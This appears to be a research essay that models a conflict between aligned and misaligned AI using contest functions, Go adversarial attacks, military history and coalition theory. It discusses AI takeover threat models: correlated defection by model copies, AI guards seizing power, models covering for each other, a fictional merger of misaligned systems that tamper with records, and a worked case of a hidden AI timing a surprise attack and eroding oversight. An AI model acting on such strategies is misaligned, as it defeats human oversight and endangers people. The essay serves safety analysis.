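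The ratio form with m = 1 gives a player with 14% of its opponent's compute a 12% chance of winning (14 out of 114). To match the adversary's results against KataGo, the formula would need an effectiveness multiplier that counts each unit of the adversary's compute as about 230 of KataGo's. A player that effective should easily beat any human, but amateurs beat the adversary because it plays Go badly and relies on a mistake that a human opponent would not make.

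This pattern is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. No value of m or e can reproduce it, because the ratio form gives each player a single strength, which makes the odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If the adversary's odds against KataGo are 32 to 1, and KataGo's odds against an amateur are 100 to 1, the adversary's odds against the amateur must be 3,200 to 1. The difference form has the same problem, because it also gives each player only one number. Elo ratings also use one number per player, and Jones calls the assumption of transitivity the Elo system's central limitation.

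Wang and colleagues' adversaries show that a very strong player can still have a weakness that a much weaker one can exploit, although earlier research they cite argues that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. This doesn't contradict the Hex results, because the two-thirds rule describes contests between generalists. Jones's agents had all learned to play well in general by playing against themselves, and none had trained to beat one particular opponent.

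More compute during play improved KataGo's results only slowly. The adversary's win rate fell to 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many as before. Searching that much takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In the ratio form, the improvement corresponds to an exponent of only about a third, although this estimate rests on 50 games at the higher setting.

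The attack depended on KataGo not adapting to its losses and on the adversary being able to query KataGo's network without limit. Against two other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained on, the same adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games. But these conditions are less restrictive than they sound, because once the flaw had been found, exploiting it elsewhere took very little compute. A strong Go player on the research team learned the method by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. The same player also beat one of the two programs that had mostly resisted the adversary.

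### Defending against a tailored attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon won few games. After 1,155 more GPU-days of training against the improved KataGo, it was winning again, taking 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested defences more thoroughly, trying three. The first was to train KataGo for longer on such positions, as its later versions had been. The second was to run nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The third was to build a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the older type caused the weakness. Newly trained adversaries overcame all three defences.

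The table gives several results where both sides' compute is known. The last column shows what the ratio form with m = 1 would give the adversary.

| Opponent | Positions examined per move | Adversary's compute, relative to opponent's | Adversary's win rate | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 14% | 97% | 12% |
| KataGo of December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | under 5% | 81% | under 5% |
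| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% | 21% |

The adversary in the second row used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The adversaries in the last two rows both found variations on the ring. Humans find these variations similar and about equally easy to stop, but KataGo could not reliably apply what it had learned about one to the next.

The transformer-based program lost 78% of its games to a retrained version of the original ring adversary, which suggests that the older type of network didn't cause the weakness. But the attack took more compute than the program's own training. The program had trained for 563 GPU-days, while the adversary had taken 2,223 even before retraining.

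The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary in the third row won only 4% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and training the adversary for longer did not help. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, or that a program could keep updating while its opponent searches for flaws.

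These findings could help either side of an AI conflict. An aligned side with 90 units has enough compute to find and repair flaws in its own systems, and if it gets a copy of a misaligned system, it can look for flaws to attack there too. But if the aligned side's systems stay unchanged for months after release and the misaligned side can experiment on copies of them, the misaligned side will have the same conditions as the Go adversaries did.

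A modeller should treat such a flaw as a separate event instead of hiding it in e. Suppose there is a chance q that the misaligned side finds a flaw in time to use it, and that it then wins 97% of the time. Otherwise the reference case applies. The aligned side's chance is

p1 = (1 − q) × 90% + q × 3%

If q is 10%, the aligned side's overall chance of winning is 81%, roughly the same as when the misaligned side is twice as effective. If q is 25%, it is 68%. The 97% comes from Go and is only an illustration, but separating the two possibilities makes clear what has to be estimated. Increasing the aligned side's compute from 90 units to 900 would raise the 90% to almost 99%, but the overall chance would remain below 75% if q stayed at 25%. The extra compute would help more if the aligned side used it to lower q.

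### What the record of wars adds

Wars provide messier evidence than board games, but they are real conflicts in which the sides use different methods and adapt to each other. Hwang estimated decisiveness, the exponent in the ratio form, from two sets of battles. It was 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, using the number of troops on each side, and 3.42 for 188 cases from the Second World War. In the reference case, the aligned side has an 82% chance of winning with the first exponent and a 99.9% chance with the second.

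The seventeenth-century figures count soldiers, but the Second World War figures compare "combat power", a composite measure that the retired US Army colonel Trevor Dupuy developed to account for more than numbers. The estimates therefore don't show that war became five times as decisive in three centuries. In Jia and Skaperdas's interpretation, the exponent m is low when luck matters a great deal. A victory by a small, well-trained army looks like luck to a researcher who counts only soldiers, so a crude measure of strength tends to produce a low exponent even if real strength is highly decisive. Hwang took the higher estimate as a sign that a slight advantage really did count for more in the Second World War. Both explanations could be partly right.

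Compute has the same problem, because it is more like a count of soldiers than a measure of combat power. If compute is a poor guide to the fighting strength of AI systems, a modeller who uses it should choose a lower exponent m than one who could measure that strength directly. It would be inconsistent to pair raw compute with an exponent estimated from a much better measure.

Hwang also devised a more general contest success function that becomes the difference form when one parameter is 0 and approaches the ratio form as that parameter approaches 1. The best estimate of the parameter from the seventeenth-century battles was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which favours the ratio form. The Second World War data could not be used to choose between the two forms because they recorded only the ratio between the two sides. Hwang later used the same function in *Technology of military conflict,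 military spending, and war* (2012) to study how countries divide their resources between weapons and investment.

Another approach starts from how fighting wears each side down. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed two sets of equations during the First World War. In one set, every fighter can aim at any opponent, so a side's losses depend on how many opponents it has. If x and y are the numbers of fighters on the two sides, and a and b measure how quickly each side's opponents inflict losses on it, then

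dx/dt = −a × y and dy/dt = −b × x

It follows that b × x² − a × y² stays constant throughout the battle, so a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 90 equally effective units fight 10, the larger side wipes out the smaller and has 89.4 units left. The smaller side's units would need to be 81 times as effective for an even match.

In the other set of equations, fighters have trouble finding their targets, as in guerrilla warfare, so a side's losses also depend on how many of its own fighters are there to be hit:

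dx/dt = −a × x × y and dy/dt = −b × x × y

Now b × x − a × y stays constant. The larger side finishes with 80 units, and the smaller side needs only nine times the larger side's effectiveness to match it. The effectiveness needed to overcome a 90-to-10 disadvantage therefore depends on whether the larger side can concentrate its forces on the smaller. Lanchester's equations don't include chance, so they are better for finding this kind of threshold than for producing a probability.

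Military historians disagree about how far quality can make up for numbers. As Hwang recounts, Dupuy compared 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more effectively. The political scientist Stephen Biddle went further, arguing that an army's doctrine and tactics can sometimes make superior numbers almost irrelevant. *Deficiency of Disparity*, which examines the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, gives more weight to doctrine, readiness and the ability to project power than to broad measures of national strength.

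Germany still lost the war. According to *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a survey of research by economic historians, recent scholarship emphasizes that resources were important in deciding the world wars. Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, found that a simple model in which the two sides' resources determine their losses could reproduce the overall pattern of shipping losses in the Pacific War.

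Resources are a much poorer predictor of outcomes in international disputes more broadly. The standard measure of national power is an index that combines population, industry and military strength, among other things. Political scientists calculate a capability ratio by dividing one country's score by the sum of both scores, which is the ratio form with m = 1. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes and found it "barely better than random guessing".

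Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a different predictor from the same data, and it did better than the capability ratio by an order of magnitude. They entered the components into their model separately, so it could learn how much each one mattered, whereas the standard index fixes their weights in advance. A tenfold improvement on a very poor predictor may still leave plenty of uncertainty, but the result suggests that much of the problem comes from combining several resources into one number and comparing only the totals.

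Resources explain who won the world wars but not who wins militarised disputes, and part of the reason is probably how much each side committed. A dispute can be a threat or a border clash, in which a powerful country may decide that winning isn't worth what it would take. In the world wars, the main powers mobilised much of their economies for years. The reference case, with everything committed, looks more like a world war. The early stages of a conflict with misaligned AI might look more like a dispute if people were slow to recognise the conflict or argued about whether it was serious.

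### How far games and wars carry over to AI

Board games leave out several things that could make a large compute advantage more or less valuable. A Hex player with nine times its opponent's compute still gets only one move per turn, whereas a side with nine times the compute in a real conflict could run nine times as many AI systems and act in many places at once. The games may therefore understate the advantage. They may also overstate it, because both Hex players see the whole board, follow the same rules and want the same kind of victory. In a real conflict, a misaligned AI might only need to damage a power grid that the aligned side has to keep running.

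The Go experiments are strong evidence that a system can be superhuman overall and still have a flaw that a weak opponent can exploit. They don't show how often AI systems will have such flaws outside Go, or how quickly an attentive side would repair them. An adversary in training can lose thousands of games and use up nothing but compute. Someone attacking a real company or government might get only one attempt, and a failure could lead the defenders to change their systems. That limit on attackers is less reassuring if all 90 of the aligned side's units run the same model, because they would all share any flaw.

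Hwang's data come from real wars, but they cover only battles that commanders chose to fight or could not avoid. An army outnumbered nine to one will usually retreat, surrender or hide, so estimates from battles are likely to be least reliable for lopsided contests such as the reference case. The estimates also describe people, who need food and sleep and can't be copied.

More relevant evidence could come from exercises in which AI systems attack and defend computer networks. Researchers would estimate m by varying the compute on each side, and e by swapping the sides' tools and training methods. They would also need to let the sides study each other and adapt between rounds. Otherwise the exercise would repeat the main limitation of the Hex experiments, in which no agent trained to beat the opponent it was about to face.

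## Deciding who is on each side and who might change sides

The reference case treats the aligned side's 90 units of compute as one contestant that commits everything it has. But those units would belong to competing companies and to governments that distrust one another, and some of the AI systems running on them might not be loyal. The 10 misaligned units might not be a single contestant either.

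### Why a coalition is weaker than its total

Partners in a coalition are tempted to free-ride, leaving the work to others while sharing the benefit. Kenkel and Ramsay (2025) argue in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* that because partners free-ride and compete with each other, a coalition's power depends on how much effort each member makes as well as how powerful each one is, so it is not the sum of its members' power. They built a model of how coalitions bargain in a crisis and how they fight if bargaining fails, and fitted it to data on how international disputes escalated and ended.

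Among other things, Kenkel and Ramsay estimated each country's "force multiplier", which PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* describes as how effectively a country turns material resources into military power. This is close to what effectiveness means in the reference case. Population and economic characteristics mattered most for these multipliers, and the type of government mattered less. So resources are important in their results, but simply adding them up across partners gives the wrong answer about a coalition's strength.

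We can see how large the error might be by splitting up the aligned side. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 units of compute, which is enough for a united aligned side to commit all 90 of its units. Now let nine independent groups hold ten units each, and let each group expect a ninth of the prize if the aligned side wins. A group bears the full cost of every unit it commits but gets only a ninth of the benefit, so the groups stop adding units when

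(1000 / 9) × F2 / (F1 + F2)^2 = 1

The misaligned side still commits all ten of its units, so F2 is 10 and F1 comes to about 23. The aligned side still owns 90 units but uses about 67 of them for other things, so its chance of winning falls from 90% to 70%.

This result depends on how the groups share the prize. If victory means survival, one group's survival doesn't reduce another's, and each group may value victory at the full 1,000. They will then commit all 90 units between them, even without coordinating. In *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, Boudreau and Sanders attribute free riding partly to dividing the prize in fixed shares, and they study alliances that divide it in proportion to each member's contribution instead. If the nine groups divided the prize this way, they would again commit everything, because a group that held back would lose its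 share to the others.

Some rivalry between allies can help them. Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, modelled enemies who ally against a common threat and found that distrust makes them commit more resources and free-ride less, which raises their chance of success. Garfinkel (2002), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, found that free riding can also have an advantage. Allies fight less hard, which makes conflict less severe, and this can be enough to keep alliances stable even though the winners will later quarrel over the spoils. Less severe conflict is good for the average contestant, but less so for an aligned side whose opponent is fighting as hard as it can.

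According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, nearly a quarter of the sides in 492 major battles between 1900 and 2003 were coalitions whose members fought alongside each other, and they won almost 54% of their engagements. But a coalition normally has more troops than any of its members would have alone, so each partner may still have added less than its full strength.

### Whether misaligned systems would act together

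Misaligned systems with different goals would still all face the risk that people may shut them down or retrain them. If none of them could win alone, each would have a reason to look for partners. Copies of one model might not need to negotiate, because they could already share the same goals. Advanced AI systems might also be able to make agreements binding in ways people can't, such as by jointly designing a successor that they all trust to divide the gains.

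A misaligned system has no particular reason to want another misaligned system to win. If their goals conflict, the other system's rule could be just as bad for it as human rule, and people might at least offer it something. Each system would also risk being betrayed as soon as its partner could benefit from doing so.

The contest success function can't settle this disagreement, but it implies that the systems would gain by joining forces only if m is above 1, as with the aligned groups in Taylor's symmetry argument. Suppose two misaligned systems have 5 units each, the aligned side has 90 and m is 2. Each system has a 0.3% chance of winning alone, but half of their joint chance is 0.6%, so merging doubles what each can expect. Anyone who assumes that the contest is very decisive should therefore also expect small misaligned systems to seek allies.

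AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which two misaligned systems merge. It builds on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. An American system called Agent-4 has developed goals of its own and expects its developer to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The developer of Deep-1, the leading Chinese system, tells it to study the stolen copy, and the two secretly combine into one entity made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both.

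The people opposing them unite only in part. Two of the three leading American companies merge, and the president then uses emergency powers to sell most of the third company's compute to the merged firm. The United States sets aside 15% of its AI-relevant compute for countries that will let inspectors look for Agent-4 in their data centres. But more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4 themselves, because they fear American dominance more than the AI.

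Which side a unit of compute is on depends on whose goals it would serve in a conflict, and its owner may not know. People own the computers in those countries, so a modeller who counted compute by owner would put them on the aligned side. But Agent-4 runs on those computers and uses its position to gain influence over the countries' armed forces.

In the scenario, the merged systems never fully trust each other. Each would do best to cooperate while that was useful and then seize power alone, but the partnership lasts because neither is ever strong enough to do that. They estimate their chance of taking over at 10%, the same as the misaligned side's chance in the reference case, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. They eventually negotiate with the main American system, which is aligned, and get three-quarters of outer space without a war. The American system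 agrees because a war would be terrible, even though its side would probably win.

The scenario is very weak evidence about what real AI systems would do. Its author explored the version in which the deal holds, largely because that version was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped choose the events, found them a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. The scenario is useful for checking whether a model could represent such events, and a model with two fixed totals could not.

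### What a defection costs

A defection occurs when a system that people counted on the aligned side acts for the misaligned side. Whether the system changed or was never aligned, the calculation subtracts its compute from the aligned side's total and adds it to the misaligned side's.

Suppose the aligned side has 90 units of compute against 10. If 10% of its compute defects, the split becomes 81 to 19, and with m = 1 its chance of winning falls from 90% to 81%. If the same nine units merely stop working, the split is 81 to 10 and the chance is still 89%. A unit that defects therefore reduces the aligned side's chance of winning by about nine times as much as one that stops working. A modeller who has an estimate of how often systems would "fail" in a conflict needs to know whether failing means defecting or ceasing to work.

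Once 40 of the 90 units have defected, the two sides are equal and each has a 50% chance of winning for any value of m.

Buying more compute is a poor remedy for defection. If the aligned side had 900 units instead of 90 and a tenth still defected, it would have 810 units against 100, and its chance of winning would be 89%. With m = 1, extra compute could never raise that chance above 90%, because a tenth of the added units would defect too.

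### When every copy turns at once

The calculation so far assumes that a steady tenth of the aligned side's units defect, but AI systems may not defect at a steady rate. A company can run a million copies of one model. If something in the model's training makes a copy turn against people in a certain situation, every copy in that situation may do the same, even if the copies don't communicate or plan together.

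Suppose all 90 aligned units run copies of one model, and there is a 10% chance that every copy defects. In nine cases out of ten, the reference case applies. In the tenth, all 100 units are on the misaligned side, and people have lost before the contest begins. The average is 0.9 × 90%, or 81%, the same as before.

The averages match because, with m = 1, each unit that defects lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, no matter how many have already defected. The average therefore depends only on the expected number of defectors. With m = 2, later defections lower the chance of winning much more than early ones, so the two cases have different averages.

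| Decisiveness m | A tenth of the units always defect | 10% chance that all defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 95% | 89% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% |

Whether defections are correlated matters even when m = 1, because the risks are quite different although the averages are equal. Someone who works only with m = 1 could easily miss this. If defections are uncorrelated, the aligned side always has a large majority of the compute and will probably win. If they are correlated, there is a one in ten chance that it has nothing to fight with.

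The obvious response is to use several different models. The next table divides the aligned side's 90 units equally among some number of models. Each model has an independent 10% chance of defecting, and if it defects, all its copies defect too. The table uses m = 2.

| Number of models | Aligned side's average chance of winning | Chance that at least one model defects | Chance that the misaligned side ends up with most of the compute |
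|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 27% | 3% |
| 9 | 93% | 61% | 0.1% |

Using three models instead of one makes some defection much more likely but a complete collapse much rarer, so the average hardly changes. AI Futures Project makes the related point that, in a race with several leading companies, greater variety makes both aligned and misaligned systems more likely to appear. Whether using several models is worthwhile depends on how much worse a total loss is than a dangerous fight.

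These figures probably overstate the benefit of using different models. Developers train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output. If the models share a flaw as a result, their defections won't be independent, and nine models might offer little more protection than one.

Human soldiers can also give up together, although for a different reason. In *Until the Bitter End?*, Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) explain battlefield surrender as a collective action problem. An army wins only if its soldiers fight as a unit, and each soldier decides whether to fight based on whether the others seem likely to, so surrender can spread. AI systems might give up together for either reason, since copies could make the same choice independently and different models could watch one another to see which side was winning.

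Tests on AI systems should be better evidence about this than wars are. Researchers can ask one model to check another's work and count how often the checker disobeys its instructions by covering up what it finds. But they could not choose between the two columns of the first table from that rate alone. If a model covers for others in 10% of tests, each copy might have a one in ten chance of doing so on any occasion, or every copy might do so reliably in a tenth of the situations tested. The second possibility is more dangerous because a real conflict might put all the copies in one of those situations at once. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to repeat each test with many copies and report whether the copies failed in the same situations.

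### Guards strong enough to seize power

To hold off a misaligned side, people would need powerful AI systems of their own, which might then be able to take over. Political scientists call the same problem in human governments the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites research finding that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

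McMahon and Slantchev built a small model to find out whether the dilemma is as hard as it sounds. A ruler picks a general and decides how many resources to give the general, who then attempts a coup or stays loyal. An external threat then arrives, and whoever commands the army must defeat it. Both fights follow the ratio form with m = 1.

Let g be the general's strength, which is competence multiplied by resources, measured in units of the ruler's own guard. Let T be the strength of the threat. The general values ruling at 1, serving the present ruler at b and being defeated at 0, and attempting a coup costs c. A loyal general has only the external threat to beat and can expect

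b × g / (g + T)

A rebel has to beat the ruler's guard first and then the threat, and can expect

g / (g + 1) × g / (g + T) − c

A larger threat makes victory less likely for both the loyal general and the rebel, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the coup. At some point the coup is no longer worth it. Rearranging the two expressions shows that the general stays loyal if

T ≥ (g / c) × (g / (g + 1) − b − c)

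Suppose the ruler's guard has strength 1, the general has strength 9, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The general then stays loyal only if the threat's strength is at least 27. If the threat's strength is 9, a coup is worth 0.35 to the general and loyalty is worth 0.25, so the general rebels.

The ruler can prevent this by making service more rewarding. If b rises to 0.7, the general stays loyal against a threat of 9. The ruler can also give the general fewer resources. Cutting the general's strength from 9 to about 4.3 secures loyalty too, but it lowers the chance of beating the threat from 50% to 32%.

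McMahon and Slantchev concluded that the usual statement of the dilemma is flawed. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always find some combination of benefits and limits that keeps the general loyal, and a grave threat makes that easier. Problems arise when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small will provide too little to deal with a large one, while one who thinks it is probably large will provide more, which the general will use for a coup if the threat turns out to be small.

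People relying on AI systems for protection could easily be in the position of the less informed ruler. They would probably depend on their own systems to tell them how strong the misaligned side was, and a system with goals of its own might have reason to exaggerate that strength. The model also implies that victory can be dangerous, because once the threat is gone, T is zero and the general in the example has a strong reason to rebel.

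A general in this model gets nothing if the external threat wins. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that real armies can also stand aside and let the ruler fall. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may have little reason to save the old one. In Paine's account, only a radical movement that threatens the regime's entire elite makes a competent army loyal.

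Applied to AI systems, Paine's argument suggests that whether a guard fights the misaligned side may depend on what it expects to happen to it if that side wins. A guard that expected to be deleted would have a reason to fight, while one that expected to be kept running, or to merge with the winner, might see no reason to take the risk. Neither argument is a worry if the guard really does care about people's interests. They concern systems that people have classed as aligned because they have behaved well so far, and such systems may not care about people's interests.

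### Desertion and defection in wars since 1800

In his book *Divided Armies*, the political scientist Jason Lyall studies which armies collapse and why. *Replication Data for: Divided Armies*, his public dataset for the book, covers 229 belligerents in 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. It records desertion, defection and armies' violence against their own soldiers. It also includes a measure of military inequality, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of an army's soldiers come from ethnic groups that the state discriminates against or represses.

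Lyall summarised the results in *The Strongest Military Is an Inclusive One*, an essay that Al Majalla reprinted from *Foreign Affairs*. Highly unequal armies had a 75% chance of suffering more casualties than they inflicted, compared with 25% for more equal ones. Mass desertion was fairly rare in diverse but equal armies and almost inevitable in very unequal ones. In 1898, a much smaller Anglo-Egyptian force crushed a 60,000-strong army of the Mahdist state at Omdurman, in what is now Sudan. Most accounts credit the machine gun for the victory. Lyall adds that the Mahdist army drew most of its soldiers from groups its own ruler had attacked, and that half of these soldiers deserted or defected well before the battle.

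A count of the Mahdist state's recruits before the war would have greatly overstated its strength. Defections were uneven across the army, and soldiers who had the same reason to leave tended to leave together. A review in Lawfare explains that collective punishment builds solidarity within the groups that suffer it, which makes organised desertion and defection more likely.

Guarding against disloyalty also weakens armies, even if nobody defects. Lyall describes commanders who mixed their units so that soldiers from one group could not band together, gave up tactics that would have made it easier to slip away, or posted special detachments behind the line to shoot anyone who retreated. An aligned side that doubted its own systems would suffer similar losses, in addition to the compute it used to check them.

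In *Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021), specialists admired Lyall's book but found gaps. Alexander Downes noted that among the most equal quarter of armies, more than a fifth still suffered mass desertion. France had a very equal army in 1940, yet two million of its soldiers surrendered within six weeks. Kristen Harkness thought that Lyall paid too little attention to the opponent. The Mahdist army was far more equal in its first war than in its second and fought better, as the theory predicts, but it fought mostly Egyptian troops in the first war and a large British force in the second. Even in the first war, it did badly in its two battles against British soldiers.

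The wars Lyall studied show that large forces can lose much of their strength to defection and desertion before a battle, and that outsiders can sometimes predict which parts of a force will leave. So there is reason to estimate defection separately for each kind of AI system instead of applying one rate to the whole aligned side. Lyall's findings don't supply those rates, because ethnic repression has no clear counterpart among AI systems and a model's copies have more in common than any group of soldiers.

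### Defection from the misaligned side

Misaligned systems might also defect by informing on one another, refusing to take part in an attack or accepting an offer from people. When m is 1, each unit that joins the aligned side raises that side's chance of winning by one percentage point.

Equal rates of defection shrink the larger side, however, because the same fraction of it is more units. If a tenth of each side defects, the aligned side loses nine of its 90 units and gains one, so its chance of winning falls to 82%. It would need nine of the ten misaligned units to defect to offset its losses.

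A defector may be worth much more for what it knows than for its compute. In the example based on the Go experiments, there is a 25% chance that the misaligned side has found a decisive flaw in the aligned side's systems, which leaves the aligned side with a 68% chance of winning. A defector that revealed enough to cut that risk to 10% would raise the aligned side's chance of winning to 81%. Five extra units of compute would raise it much less.

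People would still have to decide whether to believe the informer. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and an aligned rival evaluate each other. The rival correctly reports that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its records and casts doubt on its accuser, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned.

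The ratio form also shows when a deal could benefit both sides. Suppose the two misaligned systems, with 5 units each, now fight as one against the aligned side's 90, and people offer one of them a share of the prize to switch. With m = 1, its defection would raise the aligned side's chance of winning from 90% to 95%. That gain is worth 5% of the prize, which is also what the system could expect to get by fighting on, so there is no surplus to share. A deal would then make sense only if the system preferred a certain reward to a gamble, or if both sides wanted to avoid the damage of a fight.

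With m = 2, the aligned side's chance of winning would rise from 98.8% to 99.7%, which is worth about 0.9% of the prize, while the system would give up an expected 0.6%. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off and the abandoned partner worse off. So the high decisiveness that encourages misaligned systems to join forces also gives people more room to split them.

The harder problem is making the offer believable. Downes discusses this problem for rulers who promised repressed groups better treatment during a war. Such rulers have every incentive to break the promise once the emergency is over. In the Central Asian khanate of Kokand, a ruler offered forgiveness to tribes that sent more soldiers, and few accepted. Yet similar promises seem to have worked in Ethiopia during its war with Eritrea and in the Soviet Union during the Second World War, and Downes could not say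 why.

A misaligned system would also doubt an offer from people, since they could shut it down once the danger had passed. People would doubt the system too, because it might take the payment and change sides again. The chance of a deal therefore depends on whether each side can bind itself in advance, for example by giving a third party control of the payment, and compute totals don't measure that.

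## Allowing for concealment and surprise

A static model assumes that both sides know there is a contest, know who the opponent is, and commit their compute at the same moment. A misaligned AI would have good reason to behave well until it is ready to attack. People may then not know that they have an opponent, let alone how much compute it can use, and the AI alone would decide when the contest begins.

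### What a late start costs the defenders

When an attack came, most of the aligned side's compute would be busy with ordinary work. Its owners would need time to notice the attack, agree on what was happening and reassign the machines. Only the compute that arrives before the fight is over should go into the formula. If f is the fraction that arrives in time, the aligned side's chance of winning in the reference case is

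p1 = 90f / (90f + 10)

If only a third of the aligned side's 90 units arrive in time, 30 units face 10 and its chance of winning falls from 90% to 75%. If only a ninth arrive in time, 10 units face 10 and its chance falls to 50%.

| Aligned compute that arrives in time | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 2 | Difference form, k ≈ 0.0275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 units | 90% | 98.8% | 90% |
| Half | 82% | 95% | 72% |
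| A third | 75% | 90% | 63% |
| A ninth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A twentieth | 31% | 17% | 46% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 43% |

In the ratio form, using only a third of its compute hurts a side's chances as much as facing an opponent whose units are three times as effective. A modeller who has already raised e to allow for surprise would therefore count it twice by also lowering f. In the bottom row, the difference form gives a 43% chance to a side that never responds. That is hard to believe, so a value of k chosen to fit an open contest probably won't suit a surprise attack.

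The misaligned side can also wait for a moment when few of the defenders are ready. Suppose half of the aligned side's compute could respond in time on 90% of days, but only a ninth could on the other 10%. If the attack came on a random day, the aligned side would have an average 79% chance of winning. If the attacker could tell which days were bad and chose one of them, that chance would fall to 50%. A model that uses average readiness would therefore overstate the aligned side's chances against an attacker who can time the attack this way.

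The aligned side also does worse when it doesn't know its opponent's size. In the standard model of production and fighting, the aligned side commits 21.6 of its 90 units against the misaligned side's 10 and wins 68% of the time. If people know about only one of those ten units, because the other nine are on machines that nobody suspects, the aligned side would commit about 8.5 units by the same calculation and win only 46% of the time against the real ten.

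A late start matters less in a long fight. Suppose a ninth of the aligned compute arrives at first, and the aligned side has a 50% chance of winning if the fight ends before the rest joins and a 90% chance if it lasts long enough for the rest to join. If both cases are equally likely, the aligned side's overall chance is 70%.

### When a hidden advantage is worth using

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies when to use secret advantages such as double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. Using one to surprise an opponent usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. Axelrod mentions a dispute among historians over whether Britain let a German air raid on Coventry succeed to hide that it had broken German codes.

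In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to keep the resource hidden until the stakes first reach a certain threshold, and then use it. He illustrates this with a die game. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop after any roll and collect $3 for each spot showing. A player who always stops after one roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better makes $8.25, the best possible average, while waiting for a six loses $3 because the rolls cost more on average than the $18 prize.

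A similar calculation shows how long a misaligned AI might wait. Assume that it can launch one surprise attack, which is worth 1 unit to it in an ordinary month and 20 units in a crisis, and that one month in 20 brings a crisis. If it waits, there is a chance d each month that people discover it, and then it gets nothing. At the start of a month, the value W of holding out for a crisis is

W = 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × (1 − d) × W

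If d is 5%, W is about 10.3. In an ordinary month, attacking gets the AI 1 unit, while waiting is worth 95% of W, or about 9.7 units. The AI should therefore wait. With the other numbers unchanged, attacking in an ordinary month is better only if the monthly chance of discovery is above about 49%.

Quiet periods are therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a hidden misaligned side exists, and then a year passes with no crisis, no attack and no discovery. Someone who expected a hostile AI to attack with a 20% chance each month would now put the chance that one exists below 2%. But the AI in this example would not have attacked in any of those months, so the absence of attacks says nothing about whether it exists. The only reassurance comes from searches that found nothing. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, a hidden AI would escape notice for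 a year 54% of the time, and the estimate should fall to

0.2 × 0.54 / (0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8) = 12%

With a 1% chance of discovery each month, the estimated probability should fall only to 18%. A crisis that passed without an attack would be much stronger evidence, unless the AI expected a bigger crisis later.

Axelrod thought leaders may be overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes get large. An opponent who is saving a surprise will be predictable on unimportant occasions, which make up most of the record that leaders learn from. He also thought better observation technology might increase the potential for surprise and deception. That could happen with AI if people trusted their monitoring so much that fooling it became more valuable.

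The threshold rule depends on some simplifications. Axelrod treated the stakes as outside the owner's control, whereas a misaligned AI might be able to raise them by creating a crisis. He also noted that in a broader class of models the best policy need not be a threshold. And if the risk of discovery builds up each year, a resource saved through a long gap between important events is more likely to be discovered before it is used. Its owner then has a reason to use it in peacetime, for example to influence the other side's defence spending. A misaligned AI might quietly steer people away from investing in oversight, which wouldn't look like an attack.

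Searching harder for hidden AI systems makes waiting less valuable to them and might bring an attack forward. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether a similar pressure to attack could build between two rational sides, as each one's fear of attack gives the other more to fear. An early attack could still be better for people than a late one. In the example above, it would come in an ordinary month, when success is worth a twentieth as much to the AI.

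### Why the two sides might disagree about the odds

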